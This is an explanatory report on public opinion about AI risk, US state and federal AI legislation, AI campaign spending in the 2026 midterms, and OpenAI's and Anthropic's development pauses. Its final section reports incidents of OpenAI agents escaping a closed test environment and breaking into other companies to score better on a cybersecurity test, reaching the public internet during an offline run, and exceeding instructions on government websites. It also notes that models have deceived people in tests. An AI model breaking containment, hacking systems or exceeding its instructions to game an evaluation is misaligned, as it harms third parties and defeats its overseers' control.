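On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested which of 18 short messages would best motivate 1,063 Americans to act. There were three messages on each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four messages at random, by choosing the ones most and least likely to make them do something, such as sign a petition or contact a representative. Forcing a choice prevents people from rating everything highly. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children.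 Existential risk came last overall and last or second to last in most groups, though 18- to 24-year-olds put it fourth.

They offer three psychological reasons. People avoid thinking about their own deaths and may reject a message that forces them to. People also underestimate exponential growth, so fast progress in AI sounds like fantasy to them. Finally, they engage more easily with things that connect to their own lives, and nothing about a superintelligence does.

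Fear of nuclear war is a counterexample, since it led hundreds of thousands of people to protest. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that people in the 1980s had seen pictures of Hiroshima and that many remembered bombed cities from the Second World War. This is plausible, and it suggests that people have more trouble with a death they cannot picture than with death itself. They also cite *The Day After* as a film that changed opinion and policy, but surveys taken at the time provide little support for that claim.

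People are not always moved by what they say would move them, and a March 2026 trial by the research group Social Change Lab came closer to measuring behaviour. It randomised 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI and then measured their willingness to act. By the end, more than a quarter had signed a real petition for AI regulation. On an index where environmental harm scored 100, job loss, the best theme in the American test, scored 58, and extinction came last with 14. Extinction mobilised few people in both studies, but the most effective theme differed.

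Campaigners may conclude that they should talk about jobs and children instead. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that this would make AI a bigger political issue, and that the resulting pressure would produce measures against every kind of AI risk. The last step is the weak point, because a law that keeps children away from chatbots does nothing to slow a race to superintelligence, and a politician who has passed one can say that the problem has been dealt with. Local anger over data centres is a partial exception, because stopping one leaves less computing power for AI whatever the protesters' reasons. In early 2026 a petition with more than 1,800 signatures stopped a proposed data centre in one Pennsylvania town. By comparison, about 300 people attended a London march in February against the risk of extinction, the largest such protest its organisers had held.

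Other critics have worried that talk of extinction makes people less concerned about harms that AI already causes. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Accounts of existential risk made participants more concerned about a catastrophe and no less concerned about immediate harms. The experiments did not measure how legislators would divide their limited time between the two.

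### People who see more risk and want more weapons

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) found that fear of AI does not always lead people to want less of it, so a more worried public would not necessarily push in one direction. In January 2026, Ipsos polled 9,000 people for the study, 1,000 each in China, Taiwan, the United States, Britain, Finland, France, Germany, Italy and Spain. Respondents rated six military uses of AI, from analysing satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. They also said how far they expected AI to cause unemployment, loss of control over people's lives, manipulation of voters and threats to humanity's existence.

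Jungherr and colleagues found that people who saw more risk in AI were slightly more willing to let armies use it. They had predicted the opposite before collecting the data. With other attitudes held constant, each extra point of perceived risk on the seven-point scale went with 0.10 points more support, so someone at the top of the scale would be about 0.6 points more supportive than someone at the bottom. Support was more strongly linked to belief in AI's benefits, at 0.45 per point, and to a hawkish view of foreign policy, at 0.17. The link with perceived risk was fairly consistent across the nine countries and held even for the fully autonomous weapon, which was the least popular use in every country.

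Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some people may fear AI because they think it is powerful, and expect other states to use it anyway, so an army without it looks vulnerable. Similarly, a developer who hears that AI could overpower humanity may become keener to build it first. Another of their explanations is that a high risk score shows only that someone considers AI important, since many people think it is both very promising and very dangerous. Their survey cannot distinguish between these explanations. It is also possible that some respondents tend to give high scores to whatever a survey asks. Support for military AI also rose with confidence in the international order, which Jungherr and colleagues had not expected either.

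These results are evidence against assuming that a worried public will demand restraint from its own army. They do not show that frightening people makes them want AI weapons, because the survey took place only once and the association is small.

The same doubt applies to support for slowing down. Donald Trump's main argument against a slowdown is that China would gain an advantage, but neither Quinnipiac nor Politico tested it. Quinnipiac asked only what AI companies in the United States should do, and Politico asked people to weigh risks against benefits. Slightly fewer than half of AP-NORC's respondents said competing with China was highly important, while eight in ten said so about human control. Republicans gave competition with China more weight than Democrats did. These ratings suggest that the argument about China has weak initial support, but they do not show how persuasive it would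 be in a campaign. A proper test would ask half of a sample about slowing down and the other half about slowing down while China did not. The nuclear freeze is a reason for caution, since it had wide support and doubt that the Soviet Union would honour it was just as widespread.

### Why worried people carry on as before

In YouGov's *AI* (2026), a survey of 1,099 American adults taken between 31 March and 2 April, 75% wanted more regulation of AI, while 37% used AI tools at least once a week and only 26% never did. Worried users have little to gain by stopping, because they would lose something useful and remain just as exposed to a superintelligence. A shopper who refused GM soya, by contrast, at least kept it out of her own kitchen. People also gain little by giving a vote, a weekend or a donation to the cause, because one person's share of the effect is tiny.

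Most people also expect AI to affect mainly other people. In YouGov's survey, 61% thought it would affect society a lot, while 19% thought it would affect their own lives a lot. The survey also found that 46% expected its effects on society to be negative, and 28% expected its effects on themselves to be negative. Nearly two-thirds thought AI would reduce the number of jobs in the country, but only 36% of those in work were concerned about their own job, hours or pay. In Travis M.'s study, just 2.4% of participants were more worried for themselves than for society. Voters sometimes act on a danger to the country as a whole, but they need a party or candidate they think would handle it better, and AP-NORC found that few Americans thought either party was better at handling AI.

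Some of the stated belief is also weakly held. In an earlier American survey by Rethink Priorities, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was about 15%, but the most common answer was around 1%. Someone who has never considered the question has to produce a number on the spot, and probably won't make major changes to their life because of it.

AI may not stay a low priority for voters. Jain compares it with abortion. Ending the constitutional right to abortion was already unpopular, but polls did not show how badly it would hurt the Republicans until the Supreme Court ended it in 2022. His survey fits this idea, since voters opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, where AI has advanced furthest. People who worry about a harm seem to start wanting action once they can see it. Job losses will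 be visible well before most of the jobs are gone, but the public might see very little before a loss of human control.

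## American legislators, campaign money and the 2026 elections

A politician who does not fear superintelligence may still vote to slow its development if voters would punish him for refusing. American legislators have had several chances to cast such a vote since 2024. California and New York passed AI safety laws, but only after dropping the provisions that would have burdened developers most, and Congress passed no law that slowed AI development.

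### How often policy follows opinion

In *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy*, the political scientists Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro (1983) examined 357 cases between 1935 and 1979 in which Americans' answers to a repeated survey question had changed significantly. A year later, government policy had moved in the same direction as opinion in 153 cases and in the opposite direction in 78. In nearly all the others, it had not moved. When policy did change, it moved with opinion two-thirds of the time, compared with the half expected by chance. This share rose to about nine in ten when opinion had changed by 20 points or more. Policy also matched opinion more closely on salient issues.

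Page and Shapiro's findings offer campaigners some encouragement, but their sample contains few policies that the public was ignoring, because pollsters tend to repeat questions about matters already in the news. They also measured how policy responded to changes in opinion, and general unease about AI has hardly changed since 2023.

In *Testing Theories of American Politics*, Gilens and Page (2014) examined 1,779 proposed policy changes that pollsters had asked about between 1981 and 2002. They tested how well the views of middle-income people, people at the 90th percentile of income, and powerful interest groups predicted whether each change took effect within four years. When one statistical model included all three groups, middle-income support had almost no independent effect (a coefficient of 0.03, compared with 0.76 for the affluent and 0.56 for interest groups).

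Critics replied that the middle and the affluent usually want the same things, which makes their influence hard to separate. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien found in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017) that majorities of the two groups agreed on about 90% of the same proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53% of the time and the middle 47%. Omar Bashir (2015) argued that the model tended to underestimate ordinary citizens' influence, and noted that it explained only about 7% of the variation in outcomes. Gilens had already found that the affluent win more clearly when the two groups' levels of support differ by more than ten points. Ordinary Americans probably have more influence than the estimate of 0.03 suggests, but less than richer Americans.

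A less disputed finding from the same data is that even proposals with 80% public support took effect only about 43% of the time, because the American system gives opponents many chances to block a change. This matters more for AI because the large majority of Americans who would require AI companies to meet safety standards can't count on getting them.

### California's two bills

The extinction warnings of 2023 led fairly directly to a California bill, SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. One co-sponsor was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, the group that had published the one-sentence statement on extinction. The bill covered models whose training took more than 10^26 calculations and cost more than $100 million. It would have required developers to write a safety plan, hire an outside auditor every year and make sure they could shut a model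 down. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass deaths or $500 million of damage.

If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat, the state could have sought up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. If that computing power cost $1 billion, the first penalty could have reached $100 million. Such a penalty could make racing less attractive even to a developer that did not fear a catastrophe, although the rule against release might have cost the developer more than any fine.

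The bill's opponents included OpenAI, Google, Meta, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and eight California Democrats in Congress. Hinton, Bengio and Musk supported it. In August Wiener dropped from the bill a planned state agency, criminal penalties for lying to it, and most of the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Anthropic had requested some of these changes.

The bill's supporters and opponents each had a poll. In YouGov's poll for the Economic Security Project, which backed the bill, 78% of American voters supported it. In the California Chamber of Commerce's poll, where the question included a warning that small start-ups might face fines of tens of millions of dollars, 28% supported the bill and 46% opposed it. The 50-point gap in support suggests that most respondents had no opinion of the bill and were reacting to how it was described.

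Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest models, although smaller ones might be as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether a model was used in a risky setting. He also pointed out that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. There is no sign that the veto lost him votes.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. Large developers now have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state, and let employees raise concerns about such risks. They don't have to hire auditors or keep a dangerous model off the market. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest developer that counts as large. Anthropic endorsed the bill, while OpenAI asked California to accept compliance with federal or European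 rules instead.

The leading companies began publishing similar plans voluntarily in 2023 and 2024, so SB 53 required little new of them. Its main effect is to make those plans harder to abandon. That has some value in a race, because no company has to worry that its rivals will save money by quietly dropping theirs. But a company that publishes its plan and reports its incidents can still train new models as fast as it likes.

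### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act by large margins in June 2025. Assembly member Alex Bores, who used to work in technology, and state Senator Andrew Gounardes wrote the bill. Like SB 1047, it would have stopped developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Supporters cited a poll in which more than 80% of New Yorkers backed it.

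Governor Kathy Hochul then had six months to decide, and technology companies and investors lobbied her to veto the bill. She first proposed replacing most of its text with that of California's law. In December 2025 she signed it on condition that the legislature amend it. The amended version dropped the rule against release and cut the penalties by 90%. It also created an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers, and kept a shorter deadline than California's for reporting incidents.

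| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act as agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer must hold back a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Time allowed to report an incident | 72 hours | 15 days (24 hours if lives are in imminent danger) | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty, first violation | 10% of training compute cost | $1 million | $10 million | $1 million |
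| Maximum penalty, later violations | 30% of training compute cost | $1 million | $30 million | $3 million |

In both states, legislators approved a rule that could have kept a dangerous model off the market, and the governor rejected it. Governors have more to lose if a big employer leaves, and both had reason to think that few voters would notice the difference between the strong version and the weak one. Even so, probably neither law would exist without the warnings. A state worried only about jobs or fake images would have had no reason to write rules for models trained with more than 10^26 calculations.

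### The attempts to block state laws

Developers who dislike state AI laws have asked Congress to override, or preempt, them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed Trump's tax and spending bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas tied the ban to federal money for broadband. Seventeen Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general from both parties opposed the ban. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, feared it would block state laws that protected children and musicians. She agreed with Cruz on a five-year version, then withdrew her support the next day.

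On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause banning state regulation of AI. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz knew by then that he had lost and voted for removal himself. Public opinion probably helped a little, since polls showed far more voters against the ban than for it. But the arguments that worked were mostly about children, musicians and states' rights, and the risk of extinction played a small part. The vote imposed no rules on developers, but it left states free to impose their own.

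Another attempt, through the annual defence bill, failed at the end of 2025. That December, Trump then signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some broadband money. The privacy group EPIC argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase a state's law, and it has contested every federal move since, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported six months after the order that states were increasingly passing their own rules despite it.

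In June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft bill that would override state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). In exchange, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would face audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). California's SB 53, which the draft would have suspended, does not require audits, so this part of the draft was stronger on catastrophic risk. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and labour unions and consumer groups also objected. The strongest defenders of state laws mainly wanted to protect rules about consumers and workers. Congress had not passed any version by early December.

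### Congress after the September warnings

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic after four months and given up his shares, wrote that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Several current employees publicly agreed. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reported that dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action within three days. Most were Democrats, but Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI. That weekend Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, said lawmakers had to "act urgently" (ABC News, *House Democratic Leader Jeffries calls on lawmakers to 'act urgently' on AI*, 2026).

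Making these statements required no sacrifice, and some members did not believe the warning at all. A senior Democrat on one committee told Solender anonymously, "I think he's wrong," and added that people who made extreme predictions usually lost credibility. The same member supported a proposal for a special committee on AI because it would spare staff from having to learn about the subject. Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona had suggested such a committee publicly, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, had done so privately. Jeffries had not decided whether to create it.

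Lieu was also promoting a bill with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, that would require developers to build a "kill switch" into AI systems that lets a person turn them off. The bill attracted support from both parties partly because it would require so little of developers. Moran wrote that week that "we need AI to flourish", and a developer could add a switch without slowing down. A switch would be useful against a malfunctioning system that stays on its owner's computers, but much less useful against a superintelligence that had copied itself elsewhere or persuaded people not to use the switch.

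The bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, both on the left, would burden developers far more. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that it would ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to show the department their plans before developing a model and get its approval before releasing one. The ban on superintelligence would be permanent, according to Barrett's *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years, according to Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* (2026).

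The bill would also ban systems with early signs of superintelligence, including the ability to deceive people, to modify their own functions or to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Researchers have observed existing models deceiving people in tests, so a strict reading of the bill could ban products that millions of people use. Casar said the pause would not cover all AI systems.

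Some people in the industry told Casar that a compulsory American pause made no sense without an international agreement. The bill would order the government to seek an agreement, but the pause would take effect even without one. In Roussel and colleagues' model, pausing alone is a much better choice for a country with a comfortable lead than for one that is level with its rival. By that logic, people who think America is far ahead of China, as Trump said it was that same week, have a weaker argument against the bill than people who think the two are close.

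Sanders and Casar introduced their bill when Republicans controlled both chambers, so it had no chance of passing in 2026. Even the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on AI risks, praised the two men but did not endorse the ban. When the alarm began, the House had only four working days left before the election. Its Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, used some of that time for a narrow bill on data centres and scheduled nothing broader on AI. According to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), by late September the only measure with a plausible chance of passing before the election was a "relatively toothless" one on AI's effect on electricity bills.

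This is a slightly unfair test, since Congress seldom passes anything important in the last weeks before an election. But leaders can change the schedule when they think voters are demanding it, and Johnson evidently did not think they were.

### What the campaign money was for

Politicians also had to consider what would happen to them if they regulated AI. Super PACs are committees that can spend unlimited money on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on contests for 68 seats in Congress in 2026, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

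The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. It began in August 2025 with about $100 million, including $25 million each from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among its biggest donors. According to Citation Needed, the network was modeled on Fairshake, a cryptocurrency network that had rewarded friendly candidates in both parties and attacked unfriendly ones. This method works mainly by deterrence, because politicians who see a colleague lose an election after opposing an industry may decide to leave that industry alone.

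Public First, the main rival network, wants stronger safeguards. Amodei gave it $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave millions more to an affiliated nonprofit, on condition that none of the money went to elections. A company that funds campaigns to regulate its own industry makes some sacrifice, but rules that bind every developer could also help one that already spends heavily on safety.

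The two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, in which voters choose each party's candidate, and 42% of it went towards supporting or opposing Bores. He co-wrote the RAISE Act and was seeking the Democratic nomination for a safe seat in Manhattan. According to Stan, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Fortune (2026) also counted other groups that favour AI safety and put the total at $27 million.

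Bores came second. The winner, Micah Lasher, got 39% of the vote and told both AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you." Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so his win isn't evidence that voters rejected it. They may have preferred him for other reasons. Bores's supporters outspent his opponents by nearly two to one, so we can't conclude that the attacks beat him.

The contest showed other politicians that writing an AI safety law may attract $8 million in attacks, but also a larger sum in support. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, refused when the White House pressed him to drop a bill on AI transparency. He openly criticised the AI super PACs and won his state Senate contest in June, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

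After the primaries, the industry became cautious. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of AI groups' direct spending had gone to close general-election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on candidates in safe seats. In October, Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### What happened in November

On 3 November 2026 the Democrats won both chambers of Congress. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) lists the contests in which AI groups intervened. The table shows those with a clear result.

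| Contest | What the AI groups did | Republican candidate |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | About $4.1 million for the Republican, Darline Graham | Lost |
| Michigan Senate | Just over $1 million for the Republican | Lost |
| Maine Senate | $810,000 for the Republican | Lost |
| Iowa Senate | $171,000 for the Republican | Lost |
| Kansas Senate | $81,000 for the Republican | Lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for the Republican in the primary | Lost |
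| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for the Republican in the primary; a pro-regulation group: $612,000 against her | Lost |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against the Republican | Lost |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First: $263,000 for the Republican in the primary | Won |

The Republican lost eight of the nine races, regardless of what the AI groups had done. Public First failed in Alabama, where it had backed a Republican, and succeeded in Colorado, where it had opposed one. A national swing to the Democrats explains nearly all of this pattern, so the results are very weak evidence of how voters felt about AI regulation. Public First nonetheless called the night a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation.

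The share of voters who considered AI the country's most important issue in the 2026 midterms must have been small, as it had been in June. In the AP Voter Poll of about 80,000 people, about four in ten named the economy and about three in ten the state of democracy (PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026)), which leaves roughly three in ten for immigration, healthcare, war, AI and everything else combined. Roughly four in ten said they were voting for Congress partly to express opposition to Trump, according to WGAU's *How America voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026). Living costs also ranked well ahead of AI in an earlier AP-NORC survey, summarised in EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026).

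*Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that in September voters trusted Republicans only slightly more than Democrats to handle AI. A voter who feared superintelligence above everything else would therefore have had trouble knowing which party to vote against.

### The vote against data centres

Voters rejected data centres, the warehouses of computers on which AI runs, in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures, Stan reports. Unlike a contest between candidates, a ballot measure isolates the issue, so these results are by far the best evidence from the election that hostility to some part of the AI industry can decide a vote. Rejecting data centres was also costly, at least for places that gave up tax revenue and construction work.

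In exit polls, more than half of voters called data centres a major factor in their choice, and large majorities opposed having one nearby (CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026)). Most of those opposed voted for Democrats. But most Republican voters were also opposed, and most of them still voted Republican, so the issue probably led fewer voters to switch parties than its prominence suggests. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger about data centres with helping the Democrats win key contests. The most plausible example is South Carolina, where the Democrat, Annie Andrews, nicknamed her opponent "Data Center Darline", and the industry's money made the nickname somewhat more convincing.

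People can oppose a data centre because of its noise, its water use or its effect on electricity bills, and many of them would be satisfied if the company built it in the next county. If only a few counties refuse, companies build elsewhere, but refusals in most places would slow every developer in the AI race that could not build abroad.

The two parties in Congress have started to divide over AI. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) describes a Newsweek scorecard that rated members from one (sceptic) to five (booster). Republicans averaged 3.64 on data centres and Democrats 1.97, although ratings on AI in general were mixed within both parties. Groups sceptical of AI spent $9 million attacking Republicans and less than $1 million attacking Democrats. If only one party comes to support restraint, its chances will depend on who wins elections,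 as happened with Biden's order on AI, which lasted until Trump returned to office.

Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, links the election result to a $2.5 trillion fall in technology shares over the following days. If that reading is right, investors valued AI companies less because they expected tighter rules and fewer data centres, even before any law had passed. But share prices also fall for other reasons, and a few days of trading aren't enough to separate those from the effect of the election.

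### What the new majority has promised

Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. Lawmakers, aides and campaigners expect many bills on AI systems and data centres (Claims Journal, *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress*, 2026). That would be a sharp change from the outgoing Congress, which mostly promoted AI and declined to restrict it. But other matters will probably come first. House Democrats plan to start with healthcare and the war with Iran (ABC News, *House Democrats will start their majority focused on boosting healthcare*, 2026). In the Senate, Chuck Schumer has promised opening bills on stock trading, healthcare and tariffs (PBS News, *Schumer says Democrats will launch new majority with bills on stock trading*, 2026).

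McQue (2026) notes in *Regulating AI will being a top priority for congressional Democrats* that any AI bill will also meet strong opposition from the Trump administration. Congress needs two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto, so a law that slowed frontier developers would need either Trump's signature or dozens of Republican votes. Democrats could avoid a veto by adding AI rules to a spending bill that Trump wants to sign, but they will have only a few such chances and many other demands to make. Rules on data centres look easiest to pass, because so many Republican voters want them too. Republican legislators would find a pause on advanced AI much harder to support, and most of their voters have not yet shown that they would punish them for opposing it.

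## How AI developers responded to the alarm of September 2026

AI developers did not need Congress to slow down, since each could legally do so alone. Between July and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each delayed training new models and lost time against close rivals. OpenAI's delays followed its own security failures, and the first came weeks before the public alarm. Anthropic's delay came after the alarm, and the company said no incident had prompted it, so public fear is more likely to have contributed to its delay than to OpenAI's.

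### Safety policies that depended on rivals

OpenAI and Anthropic had both made their safety policies depend partly on what their competitors did. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out when a model is too dangerous to build or release. In April 2025 the company added that it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the danger had changed, to announce the adjustment, and to make sure the adjustment did not add much to the overall risk.

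Anthropic's policy began in 2023 as a promise to stop training more capable models if its safeguards weren't ready. A later version let the company lower those safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same level of danger without them, since Anthropic would then be adding little to the risk. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop even if its competitors continued. The new policy committed it to match or exceed competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and the risk of catastrophe was significant.

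These conditions are reasonable, because a developer with careless rivals gains little by being careful alone. But OpenAI's clause lets the least careful company lower the standard for everyone else. Under Anthropic's clause, no developer would have to wait if each thought a rival was ahead.

One of OpenAI's promises that mattered in August 2026 did not depend on what rivals did. If a model reached the "critical" level of danger, the company would have to slow its development until better controls were in place.

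### The summer before the alarm

On 4 June Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a way to coordinate a worldwide pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. It disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of its code, and warned that AI might soon be able to build its own successors without much human oversight. It argued that people should be able to choose a slowdown or a pause if they needed one, and tied the idea to systems that could verify what other developers were doing, but it did not offer to stop. Felstead (2026) pointed out on the legal site Lawfare that an agreement to slow down or pause might be illegal, because antitrust law generally stops competitors from agreeing to produce less.

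On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a closed testing environment and broken into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score better on a cybersecurity test. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, had contained the intrusion days before OpenAI realised that its agents were responsible. Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause training.

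A week later, staff at the leading companies published a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". A copy of the list made that day (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) shows 1,134 signatories, and the number soon passed 1,200. According to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), the signatories included Amodei, several of his co-founders, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety. OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

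The petition asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development, but it did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that many signatories "don't want a pause" and only wanted the option of one. Some went further, including Leo Gao of OpenAI, who compared what was coming to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race."

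Signing carried little risk, especially after senior executives had signed, but 267 of the first 1,134 signatories still withheld their names. Some may have feared disapproval, as people do in Kuran's model. Even so, the petition made it common knowledge that many people at rival companies shared the same worry. The one-sentence statement of 2023 had done this only for a few executives and scientists.

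The signatories said that "intense competitive pressure" kept any one company from slowing down alone. Axios called this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by racing whatever its rivals do. Tools for checking on rivals would then help only if they came with penalties for cheating. Someone who asks mainly for a way to verify a slowdown is behaving more like a player in an assurance game, who would slow down if sure that rivals would too.

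OpenAI had found that an upcoming model, Astra, was much better at hacking than its predecessors. It paused some internal work on the model and delayed its wider release, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026) reported on 8 August. Ten days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed the slowdown to the attack on Hugging Face and to early evidence that Astra might reach the critical level in cybersecurity.

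OpenAI halted Astra's reinforcement learning for two weeks, according to *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model improves by trial and error. OpenAI also put later training plans on hold. Mia Glaese, who leads safety work there, said the company was "very far from everything running back to normal". Time's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI was moving resources to safety.

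OpenAI made a real sacrifice three weeks before the public alarm began. It was following its own written policy after an embarrassing failure that it could not have hidden from the companies its agents had attacked.

### From a resignation to a call to slow down

On 8 September Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives". His post had more than 110 million views within days, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. The controversy grew sharply when Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI do what people intend, backed him publicly. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," Hubinger wrote. He put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at more than 10%. He also said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping a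 superintelligence under control, although he judged current models to be low-risk.

These estimates were not new. Hinton had estimated 10% to 20%, and Amodei had said in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Grace's surveys had found similar views among researchers for years. Millions of people now learned what AI developers already believed, and the developers knew that the public had learned it.

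Altman responded before Amodei. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported on 11 September that, at an OpenAI staff meeting that week, he had discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival developers. This was closer to a conditional offer to stop than anything the heads of the companies had said publicly in 2023, though he was speaking to his own employees rather than to rivals.

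On Saturday 12 September Amodei published an essay of nearly 4,000 words called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that the industry "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". Referring to the attack on Hugging Face, he warned that within six to twelve months a swarm of rogue agents might be able to take over the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, summarises his three proposals:

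1. AI companies would let outside evaluators work inside them.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments would work with authoritarian ones, as far as possible, to extend the effort worldwide.

When the heads of three rival AI developers called for a slowdown on the same day, none of them committed to slowing down. Anthropic committed only to admitting evaluators. Altman replied that he agreed about pacing and that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Musk, whose AI company is now part of SpaceX, wrote "Dario is right" but made no commitment. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, notes that Anthropic was a major customer for Musk's data centres.

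### What OpenAI and Anthropic held back

OpenAI was the first to stop again. On 20 September one of its agents reached the public internet during a training run that was meant to be offline. OpenAI ended the run and paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with outside tools. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the pause was to last until the company had confirmed that the fault was fixed and tested the system further.

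*OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced the pause hours after admitting that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on several federal government websites over the summer. Condon counts it as the company's second halt in three months. OpenAI said it expected to have to "hit pause" again as AI develops.

Anthropic announced its own delay on 30 November. It had put off pre-training its next model from November until at least January. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), written by the company's head, describes the delay as one of a series of voluntary steps. According to a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic wanted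 time to protect the model from theft and to align it better with human intentions. Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

| When | Developer | What it held back | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| July and August | OpenAI | Some training after the breach, two weeks of Astra's reinforcement learning, and later training plans | The Hugging Face attack and Astra's hacking ability |
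| From late September | OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | An agent that got onto the internet |
| November to at least January | Anthropic | Pre-training of its next model | A higher standard of safety, with no incident |

Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from improving its models to safety and security work, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026). But it continued its smaller-scale research, which Amodei said would let it make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time.

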